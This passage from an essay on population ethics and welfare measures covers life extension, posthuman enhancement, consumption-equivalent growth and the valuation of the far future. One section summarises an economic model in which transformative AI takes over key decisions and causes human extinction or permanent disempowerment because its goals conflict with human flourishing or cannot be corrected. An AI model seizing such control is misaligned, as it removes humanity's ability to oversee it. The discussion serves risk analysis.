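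On the total view, the only argument against the drug is that the later years would be worse. If they were as good as the earlier ones, the totals would be equal. There is some evidence that they could be. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, cites a survey of 60,000 adults in 40 countries in which satisfaction with life rose slightly from the twenties to the eighties, though positive feelings declined somewhat. Another study, of people aged 70 to 103, attributed the decline in positive feelings to poor health. A drug that kept people healthy might therefore keep them happy, but neither study included anyone old enough to test whether people get bored at 130.

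Blackford thought the drug would be worth developing even if Singer was right about the later years. He held that we should try to produce the most fortunate lives, and that people with the drug have better lives than those without it. He imagined a benevolent deity who can create one billion people with an average happiness of 6 out of 10, or six billion at 1.5. The larger world has more happiness each year, 9 billion units against 6 billion, but Blackford (2010), in *Bailey on life extension debate*, expected the deity to prefer the smaller one. The example is a good objection to the total view, but it is easier to accept than his conclusion about the drug, because the deity's smaller world is four times happier on average at any given moment, whereas the society with the drug is 10 per cent less happy than the one without it.

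In *Do we really want to live to be 1000 years*, Singer (2012) later suggested that fewer, longer lives may be preferable because only people who have been born can know what death deprives them of. He also thought anti-ageing research was a better bet than some much better-funded medical research, because success, even if unlikely, would bring huge benefits.

### People who already exist

Singer's scenario changes the quality of life as well as its length. Arrhenius (2008), in *Life Extension versus Replacement*, compares two outcomes in which every year of life is equally good. In outcome A, five billion people live for 100 years, and another five billion then replace them and also live for 100 years. In outcome B, the first five billion live for 200 years. Total welfare is the same in both. Outcome A has twice as many lives, so it is better by that measure, but many people prefer B.

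A critical-level view also ranks B above A. It subtracts the critical level c for each of the ten billion lives in A but only five billion in B, so B scores higher by 5 billion × c. Arrhenius objected that this gives the wrong answer when lives are bad. If all the years were equally painful, the view would still rank B higher, where half as many people suffer for twice as long.

The view also needs a very high critical level, c, to protect existing people. Suppose a couple's child can live for 80 very good years. If they have a second child, the second will live those 80 years but the first will die at 41. Even if c equals the value of 40 very good years, having the second child scores (41 − 40) + (80 − 40) = 41, while keeping the first alive scores only 80 − 40 = 40. With a higher c, the view would rank a large population of good lives below a population in misery.

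Arrhenius suggested that most people are really trying to avoid making someone worse off when nobody else benefits. In outcome A, the first five billion people lose 100 years they could have had, whereas in outcome B the second five billion never exist, so nobody is worse off. He called the view that such losses make an outcome worse "comparativism", but eventually rejected both it and the critical-level view because of what they imply in other cases.

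Comparativism also gives only a weak reason to prefer Longevity to Continuation over a million years. On this view, a person loses out only if they exist in both futures, and different people would soon be born in each. The ten billion alive at the start make up about a thousandth of the lives in Longevity.

Some writers appeal to rights instead. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research against ageing, regards the right to go on living as the most basic human right and said that population growth is a detail compared with ending the "slaughter". Cutas (2008), in *Life extension, overpopulation and the right to life*, argued that even a real threat of overpopulation could not justify withholding life extension, because people of any age have a right not to be denied meaningful life against their will. Such a right limits how we may treat people now alive, but we cannot use it to judge whether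 a future of long lives is better than one of short lives if nobody in either future has been born yet.

The disagreement is unresolved. MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, sees no reason to think a society is better when fewer people live the same total number of years, and so no justification for spending public health resources on extending the normal lifespan. Masny (2025), in *Extension and replacement*, says that the preference for extension is popular but that the literature offers hardly any fully compelling justification for it. He develops a new justification, which he also applies to animals and to humanity as a whole.

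### Projects that need long lives

So far, the value of a life has been the sum of the value of its years. Some achievements don't fit that model, because their value depends on someone having enough time to complete them. If w(L) is the value of a whole life of length L, a population of fixed size produces a total of:

P × T × w(L) / L

The best lifespan is the one with the highest average value per year, w(L) / L. In the example based on Singer's drug, the average falls from 5 to 4.5. In *How much life does a man need*, Lewis reaches a similar conclusion about life extension in general, arguing that extra years add more value in new lives than at the end of lives already worth living.

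Longer lives would, however, allow longer projects. Bostrom says he can easily imagine intellectual and practical projects that would take him hundreds of years. In another essay, he wonders what Beethoven or Goethe might have achieved if they were still alive and healthy, but admits that they might have become rigid old grumps who talked only about their youth.

A modest bonus would change Singer's verdict. If a 150-year life allowed achievements worth an extra 75 units, the value of 15 ordinary years, its value would rise from 675 to 750, or 5 a year, and the two societies would tie. A critical level of 75 would also produce a tie, because it is subtracted from the value of each life and the society without the drug has twice as many lives.

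It is hard to say whether long lives bring such a bonus. Several generations can finish a cathedral or a proof, so a project that takes 300 years doesn't always require anyone to live that long. The case for a bonus is stronger for work that depends on one person's memory and judgement, or for relationships that deepen over centuries.

### Greater cognitive ability

Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. He discusses three capacities: staying healthy and active, thinking, and feeling. He claims only that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that most people now alive could benefit from at least one way of becoming posthuman. He sets aside the costs, dangers and effects on society.

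Better thinking would include a better memory, quicker understanding and a deeper appreciation of music or humour. Bostrom imagines someone celebrating a 170th birthday who helps invent new art forms and speaks a language that grew out of English but can express thoughts that humans today could not have. The number of lives doesn't measure any of this, because a person who understands ten times as much still counts as one life.

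A measure of welfare would rise if the change made the person happier or helped them get more of what they want. If the change did neither, only a measure that includes understanding as a good in itself would rise.

Bostrom doubts that extra ability loses its value in the way extra money does. A hundred dollars means far less to a millionaire than to a poor person, but talented musicians seem at least as keen as other people to become better musicians. He acknowledges that this evidence is anecdotal and that talented people may gain more money and esteem from improving, but he expects they would still work hard at it in solitary confinement, with nobody to impress. They may also be talented because they always cared more about music, in which case their enthusiasm is weak evidence of how much anyone else would gain.

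### Better mood and less pain

Changes in happiness and pain are the easiest for a welfare measure to record. Curing everyone's depression would raise the average welfare of people who had been depressed without changing the number of lives.

Existing scales limit how large an improvement people can report. On a scale from 0 to 10, a person who already answers 10 can't report becoming five times happier. A scale with no upper limit would avoid this, but someone would have to decide what a score of 50 means.

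Constant happiness might also interfere with other things people value. Bostrom suspects that humans can feel only so much pleasure for so long before they become manic and stop responding sensibly to the world. Minds built differently might avoid this by treating a drop from great to mild pleasure as a warning, much as humans treat pain. A measure of pleasure alone would not distinguish these minds from people too blissful to notice danger.

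### New kinds of experience

Some enhancements might allow experiences that humans can't have. Bostrom compares us to children who can't understand why adults make a fuss about romantic love. He also describes a tribe in a narrow valley who hear from a traveller about plains, forests and a sea beyond the mountains. Even before exploring these places, the tribe would reasonably expect to find valuable things there, and he thinks we should expect the same of the much larger range of lives open to posthumans.

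The comparison gives a reason to think that the best posthuman lives are better than the best human ones. It is much weaker evidence about the average, since a larger range of possible experiences probably includes new kinds of misery too, and Bostrom accepts that some posthuman lives would be wretched.

A count of lives would not change if people gained a new emotion. A welfare measure could include the emotion only after someone had compared it with experiences the measure already covers. An enhanced person who remembered being unenhanced could attempt that comparison. Bostrom similarly trusts healthy 90-year-olds more than 20-year-olds to judge whether another year at 90 is worth living. But the enhancement might also have changed what the person cares about. For example, someone altered to love every experience would rate the new emotion highly whatever it was like.

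### Merged minds

If people could join their minds together, they might share memories and understand each other without explanation. But if ten people merged into one, the population count would fall by nine, the same as if nine of them had died.

The number of lives over all time is less clear. Philosophers who discuss the splitting of one mind into two disagree about whether the original person survives. Some say there were two people all along, who shared one mind until the split. Others say that the original person dies and two new people begin. When two people merge, the first view implies two lives, because both people continue in the shared mind. The second implies three, because both die and a new person begins. The experience itself could be the same under either view.

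Measuring total welfare would avoid the question if we could tell how well the merged mind was doing. It might feel the happiness of one person, or of two, or have a much richer experience than either. Humans have no experience comparing such a mind with their own, so any number would be largely a guess.

### Whether enhanced people are the same people

An improvement benefits someone only if that person survives it. In Bostrom's example, an ordinary man named Joe Bloggs might agree that Joseph Haydn had a better life. But to become Haydn, Bloggs would have to lose his memories, goals and personality, and he might not survive the change. He may also have commitments he could not keep as someone else, such as a promise to a wife who doesn't want him to change.

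Bostrom thinks enhancement can avoid these problems. The case that the person survives is strongest if the changes are gradual and the person freely chooses each one, and if they keep their memories, abilities, relationships and most of their basic desires. He points out that growing up changes a baby's mind enormously, yet we would consider it a misfortune if the baby failed to develop. The comparison is persuasive about gradual change, although an adult has many more settled goals to lose than a baby does.

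Walter Glannon argued that a lifespan of 200 years or more would be undesirable because the person at the end would share too few memories and plans with the person at the beginning. Bostrom replied that people can make plans lasting centuries, that old people often remember their youth well, and that technology might improve memory. By Glannon's reasoning, it would also be undesirable for small children to grow up, since adults don't remember being small children and small children don't plan decades ahead.

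The answer affects the count. If a person became someone new every 200 years, each of Longevity's thousand-year lives would count as five, and its total would rise from 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹³ with no change in the future except where one life ends and the next begins.

A stricter definition of "human" could change the count far more. Suppose everyone in Continuation became posthuman after 1,000 years and then flourished for the remaining 999,000. A human-only count would stop at 10¹¹ lives, a thousandth of Continuation's original total, just as if humanity had gone extinct. If the change happened gradually over many generations, the total would depend on an arbitrary cutoff date.

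Counting posthumans as people avoids that result but doesn't show how good their lives are. *Evaluating the Posthuman Future* (2016), an Erasmus Lecture published in *European Review*, concludes that it is close to impossible to judge whether a posthuman future would be ethically desirable. Bostrom partly agrees, since he allows that some pairs of lives may be too different to compare, but his argument requires only that the posthuman life be clearly better in some pairs.

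That seems right for modest changes. A person with a better memory and no chronic pain is easy to compare with the same person before those changes, and doubts about beings we can't imagine are no reason to ignore the improvement. The doubts become serious when we use a measure to judge whether a future of radically altered minds is twice as good as Continuation or a thousand times as good.

### Vast stakes for people now alive

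Resources that could support additional people could also extend and improve the lives of existing people, a point Bostrom made in 2003 about the resources of other stars. More money does little for someone already as rich as Bill Gates, but advanced technology might turn matter and energy into greater mental powers and longer lives. It is not obvious that further gains in these lose value as quickly as further gains in money do.

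Carl Shulman has used this possibility to question the common belief that person-affecting views favor a focus on short-term effects. One version of these views counts only people who will exist regardless of what we do now. Our choices affect who is born, so this version excludes almost everyone in the far future. The philosopher Michael Plant concluded that its supporters should concentrate on short-term effects. Shulman replied that if some people now alive could survive into the far future, the long-term stakes would be enormous for them.

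If all 8.3 billion people now alive lived through the Sun's remaining five billion years of steady burning, they would live about 4 × 10¹⁹ life-years, four times as many as in Settlement, without any new lives. Even a 1 per cent chance of this would give each person 50 million expected years, more than a million times the 40 years or so they have left on average.

Stopping ageing would not be enough to produce these numbers. A 1 per cent chance of the 1,400-year life expectancy in Bostrom's 2026 model adds only about 14 years. To live for five billion years, people would have to reduce their yearly risk of death from all causes combined to about one in five billion. Stored copies of their minds might make that possible, but only if a person survives when a copy replaces them. The value of a life might also stop growing at some length, in which case the later billions of years would add little.

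Shulman mentions two other ways the stakes could be vast on this view. If a person could split into several minds without dying, and all of them counted as continuing the original, people now alive could become an enormous population. There may also be long-lived aliens in distant galaxies who will exist whatever we do, because we can't affect them until light from here reaches them. Our descendants might eventually help or harm them, so humanity's future could matter on a person-affecting view for the aliens' sake.

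## Measures that combine numbers with welfare

Economists can combine the number of people with how well they live by multiplying the population N by the welfare u that each person gets from a year's consumption c:

W = N × u(c)

Like gross domestic product, W is a yearly figure, so comparing whole futures means adding it up over all their years. Calculating it requires inputs that a count of lives does not: consumption per person, how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more, and the level of consumption at which welfare is zero.

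### Population growth in units of consumption

Units of welfare mean little by themselves, so Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025), in *Population and Welfare*, translate growth in W into growth in consumption. A small change in W has two parts:

dW/W = dN/N + (u′ × c / u) × dc/c

Here u′ is the extra welfare from one more unit of consumption. Dividing both sides by u′ × c / u gives consumption-equivalent growth:

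g = g_c + [u / (u′ × c)] × g_N

Here g_c is the growth rate of consumption per person, and g_N is the growth rate of population. The result, g, is how fast consumption per person would have to grow to raise total welfare by the same amount if population stayed constant.

The expression in square brackets is the weight on population growth. It starts with u, the welfare of one extra person living for one year. Dividing by u′ converts that welfare into an amount of consumption, and dividing by c expresses the amount in years of average consumption. If the weight is 5, a year of life is worth five years of average consumption, and a 1 per cent increase in population counts as much as a 5 per cent increase in consumption per person.

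Ordinary measures of growth per person give population zero weight. In *Population and Welfare*, a set of slides on the same project, Klenow, Jones and colleagues (2023) called this extreme. They imagined two countries whose productivity rises equally. One uses the gain to consume more per person, and the other uses it to support more people at the old standard of living. Growth per person makes only the first look successful, although both had the same options. Spears and two co-authors (2022) point out that nearly every large policy affects how many people will exist, so leaving population out of a measure doesn't avoid the question of how much weight to give it.

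To estimate the weight, Adhami and colleagues used the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. If people want $740 a year to accept an additional one-in-10,000 chance of dying, they implicitly value a life at $7.4 million, the figure the US Environmental Protection Agency uses, in 2006 dollars. A middle-aged American then had about 40 years left, which makes each year worth $185,000. Dividing that by average consumption of $38,000 gives a weight of 4.87.

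This calculation assumes that a year of life is worth as much to someone who would otherwise never exist as to a worker who wants to stay alive. On a person-affecting view, extra births should instead have zero weight.

The paper's original subtitle was *The Greatest Good for the Greatest Number*. *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones* lists version 4.0 (November 2025), subtitled *Measuring Growth when Lives are Worth Living*, as conditionally accepted by the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*. The details below come from version 3.0 (January 2025), which has the same headline results as version 4.0's abstract.

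Across 101 countries between 1960 and 2019, consumption per person grew by an average of 2.1 per cent a year and population by 1.8 per cent. The weight on population growth averaged 2.7. Consumption-equivalent growth averaged 6.2 per cent a year, and population growth accounted for about two-thirds of it.

| Country | Consumption growth per person | Population growth | Weight on population | Consumption-equivalent growth |
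|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 1.8% | 2.1% | 3.4 | 8.6% |
| United States | 2.2% | 1.0% | 4.4 | 6.5% |
| China | 3.8% | 1.3% | 1.8 | 5.8% |
| Japan | 3.2% | 0.5% | 3.8 | 4.9% |
| Ethiopia | 2.5% | 2.7% | 0.7 | 4.4% |
| Germany | 2.9% | 0.2% | 4.0 | 3.7% |

The columns don't combine exactly, because each is an average of yearly figures. Mexico rises from about the 36th percentile of countries by consumption growth to the 88th by the new measure. China falls from about the 90th to the 45th, and Germany drops to the 11th. In Japan during the 2010s, a population decline of 0.15 per cent a year turned consumption growth of 0.4 per cent into a consumption-equivalent decline of 0.3 per cent.

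N counts everyone alive, so it can rise because more people are born or because people live longer. In *Supplemental Appendix for Population and Welfare*, Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025) recalculated the populations of 24 countries with death rates at each age frozen at their starting level, usually that of 1960. Population growth fell from 0.72 to 0.53 per cent a year, so longer lives accounted for about a quarter of the growth, and for most of it in Japan.

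### Where zero welfare lies

The main results use the logarithmic welfare function from the earlier calculation about sharing fixed resources, u = ln(c / c₀), where c₀ is the consumption at which welfare is zero. With this function u′ × c equals 1, so the weight is ln(c / c₀). A weight of 4.87 means that Americans in 2006 consumed about 130 times c₀, which puts c₀ at about $290 a year. This figure comes from American wages and the logarithmic form of the function, not from evidence that people living on $290 a year have lives that are neither good nor bad.

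Other reasonable assumptions change the zero point substantially. The table uses 2006 prices and η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| Assumptions | Consumption at zero welfare | Countries where the average person was below zero in 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| η = 1, life valued at $7.4 million | $290 a year | None of 101 |
| η = 1, life valued at half as much | $3,400 a year | 67 of 101 |
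| η = 2, life valued at $7.4 million | $6,500 a year | 84 of 101 |

Below the zero point the weight is negative, and every birth lowers measured welfare. Adhami and colleagues thought such results hard to reconcile with evidence on how people in poor countries value their lives. So when they tested the last two assumptions, they let η vary with consumption, so that welfare reached zero only at the lowest consumption in their data, that of Zimbabwe in 1995. Average growth, weighted by population, then fell from 5.9 per cent to about 4.5, and population still contributed a good deal. The results therefore hold when the size of the weight changes, but the test can't show that the weight is positive, because they required it to be.

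For changes as large as a singularity might bring, the consumption equivalent of population growth also depends on how it is calculated. Suppose the population doubles while everyone keeps consuming as much as Americans did in 2006. Without the extra people, everyone would have to consume 130 times as much to produce the same gain in total welfare. With them, each person could cut consumption to about an eleventh before total welfare returned to its original level. Adding up growth in small steps, as Adhami and colleagues do, equates the doubling to a 29-fold rise in consumption. The three methods give nearly the same result when the population grows by 1 per cent, but their results differ more as the change gets larger.

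If η is 2, welfare has an upper limit only about 20 per cent above the American level of 2006. No amount of consumption could then match a doubling of the population, so the consumption equivalent would not exist. Adhami and colleagues point out that their calculations rely on the total view only for people who lived and died between 1960 and 2019. Extending the formula to populations a thousand times larger requires much more confidence in the total view.

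Consumption is also an uncertain guide to welfare when new goods appear. The banker Nathan Rothschild was enormously rich but died in 1836 of an infection that no one could yet cure. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) replaces the fixed welfare function with changes in the value people place on their lives. By this method, the lifetime welfare of Americans may have grown more than fivefold since 1940, whereas the usual calculation suggests that it roughly doubled. But if the correct interest rate is 4 percentage points higher than the one used in the paper, lifetime welfare has fallen by more than half. A singularity would probably introduce new goods much faster, so estimates of u for the people who lived through it would be at least as uncertain.

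### The future in population years

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) valued the future in population years, a unit that requires no forecast of consumption. One population year is the total welfare of everyone alive today over one year, or 8.3 billion life-years of present quality.

Clancy asked whether faster science is good on balance, since it makes people healthier and richer but may also let terrorists engineer deadly viruses. Setting extinction aside, he found that the benefits outweigh the harms unless the new dangers raise the yearly death rate by more than about 0.15 percentage points, or roughly 12 million deaths a year. Forecasts from a tournament of 170 superforecasters and subject experts were well below that.

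Once extinction is considered, whether speeding up science does more good than harm depends on how much the future is worth. The experts' forecasts implied a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. On the experts' figures, in one version of the model, speeding up science does more harm than good if the future is worth more than 100 population years. On the superforecasters' figures, the threshold would be far higher. Multiplying it by 140 gives 14,000 population years, but this is only a rough guide because the two groups also disagreed about deaths short of extinction. Clancy leaned towards the superforecasters' view.

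Discounting can put almost any future on either side of these thresholds. If total welfare stays constant and each year counts for a fraction ρ less than the year before, the whole future is worth about 1/ρ years of that welfare. The table applies this to Continuation, assuming people today have a welfare of 1.

| Discount rate per year | Value of Continuation in population years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 million |
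| 0.01% | 12,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,200 |
| 1% | 120 |
| 2% | 60 |

With the experts' risk estimates, faster science looks harmful at a discount rate of 1 per cent and beneficial at 2 per cent. If total welfare grew by 1 per cent a year, the value at a 2 per cent discount rate would return to 120 population years, and faster science would look harmful again. A discount rate that accounts for possible human extinction has to exclude any danger already in the model, or the same risk is counted twice.

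Population years treat numbers and welfare as interchangeable, so Settlement and Continuation are worth the same at every discount rate.

### Growth against extinction

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, apply a welfare function to a singularity directly. They consider transformative AI, meaning machines that can do every economically valuable task better than humans, and describe the possible outcomes with four probabilities. The machines arrive with probability p₁ and then take over the most important decisions with probability p₂. With probability p₃, their goals conflict with human flourishing from the start. If not, there is still a probability p₄ that they cannot correct their goals when circumstances change. The probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is:

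p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every probability in the model is 50 per cent, p(doom) is about 19 per cent. There is a 50 per cent chance of no transformative AI and growth much as before, and a 25 per cent chance of faster growth with humans still in charge. The remaining 6 per cent is "cornucopia", in which machines run the economy for people's benefit. Growth without a takeover is 1.75 per cent a year in the model. After a takeover, growth could approach 20 to 30 per cent a year, the rate at which computing power has grown.

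In their account, doom can happen in five ways. The machines might ignore what humans consume. They might pursue too narrow a version of it, which omits something essential such as fresh water, or too wide a version, which includes something lethal. They might let the side effects of growth build up to deadly levels. Or they might stop working, leaving people dependent on an economy they can't operate.

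Welfare is the discounted sum of each year's utility, multiplied by the chance that humanity is still alive to enjoy it:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) × u(C) × M(t) dt

C is humanity's consumption relative to subsistence, and M(t) is the probability of surviving until time t. Extinction can be immediate, happen at a known later date, or become more likely as the economy grows. Utility is zero after extinction and can't be negative before it, because the model keeps consumption at or above subsistence. The formula therefore can't represent a future worse than extinction.

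Growiec and Prettner conclude that society should spend heavily on AI safety even if extinction is unlikely, and that it may be better to forgo the technology if nobody can remove the risk. These conclusions depend on η being greater than 1, which puts an upper limit on utility. If η is 1 or less, sufficiently fast growth can be worth a high risk of extinction, although society would still be willing to pay a lot for safety.

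A simplified calculation with invented inputs shows how much η matters. Suppose humanity consumes 20 times the subsistence level, the discount rate is 2 per cent, and a takeover either kills everyone at once or permanently raises growth from 1.75 to 25 per cent.

| η | Highest acceptable probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 1.5 | 13% |
| 2 | 2.3% |

The number of people does not appear in their formula. They note that steady population growth at a rate n would be equivalent to lowering the discount rate from ρ to ρ − n, but if the same rate applies in every scenario, no scenario gains an advantage from having more people. Since C is total consumption, extra people count only through what they consume. With logarithmic utility, a thousand times as many people at the present standard of living would be exactly as good as making everyone now alive a thousand times richer.

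Including population could reverse the advice. If η is 2 and a successful takeover immediately supported a thousand times as many people with the same welfare each, the highest acceptable risk in the simplified calculation would rise from 2.3 to 99.9 per cent on the total view. This assumes that humanity could never reach such a population by a safer route. If it could, extinction would prevent those lives too, which would restore the case for caution.

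### The four futures by three measures

Health economists often combine length and quality of life in quality-adjusted life-years. A year in full health has a weight of 1, and death has a weight of 0. To find the weight for an illness, researchers can ask people how much life they would give up to be cured. Someone who thinks ten years with the illness are as good as seven healthy years gives it a weight of 0.7. Some questionnaires allow negative weights for conditions that people consider worse than death.

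The table assumes that a year in Continuation has a weight of 1, and that Settlement's weight equals its welfare of 0.001.

| Measure | Continuation | Longevity | Settlement | Replacement | Information needed | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁹ | 0 | Population and duration | A year of torture adds as much as a happy year |
| Quality-adjusted life-years | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ | 0 | The same, plus a weight for each year | Improvements beyond full health add nothing |
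| Total welfare | 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ | Unknown | The same, plus a welfare scale with a zero and no upper limit | Enough slightly happy people make up for others' agony |

Counting life-years instead of lives removes the penalty on Longevity but still puts Settlement a thousand times ahead. Quality-adjusted life-years produce a three-way tie. Their scale stops at full health, so it doesn't capture that Longevity's years are five times as good as Continuation's.

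The tie also depends on what makes life in Settlement so poor. If its people were ill, a health questionnaire would probably detect the problem. If they were healthy but lonely and bored, the weight might be close to 1, and Settlement would score nearly 10¹⁹.

Total welfare reflects Longevity's better years. N × u(c) is easier to calculate because it uses consumption in place of welfare, but it would leave out an enhancement that made people happier without changing how much they consumed.

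### One number or several

Charles Jones and Peter Klenow have also combined several aspects of life in a single figure. According to Equitable Growth's *Looking beyond GDP when measuring welfare*, their measure puts living standards in France at about 92 per cent of the American level, after accounting for France's greater leisure, lower mortality and lower inequality. Each of the three raises France's score by about the same amount. Readers who think leisure should matter less can see which part of the score they disagree with. However, the figure describes an average person, so it would be the same if France had twice as many people.

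The alternative is to report lives, life-years and welfare per year separately. This works well when one future is at least as good as the other on every indicator. If everyone in Continuation became happier, only welfare per year would change, so nobody would need to weigh lives against happier years.

None of the original futures has that kind of lead. Settlement has the most lives and life-years, while Longevity has the highest welfare per year. Choosing the future that leads on the most indicators would favour Settlement, but only because two of the three indicators measure size. Adding average welfare per lifetime as a fourth indicator would produce a tie.

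Separate indicators also can't settle a choice that involves risk. If a policy would improve everyone's life but raise the chance of extinction by one percentage point, a list of indicators would show both effects but not which is larger. Decision-makers would still have to weigh them, and unwritten weights may be harder to criticise.

A single total, however, can hide how much it depends on one doubtful input. Publishing the separate indicators together with totals for several zero points and discount rates is more informative. In the invented futures, Longevity has more total welfare than Continuation wherever the zero lies, because the two have equal numbers of life-years and Longevity's are better. Settlement's standing is much more sensitive to the zero point. It would have the most welfare of the three if lives in every future were better by 0.005 a year than the table assumes, but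 it would be worse than an empty universe if they were worse by 0.002.
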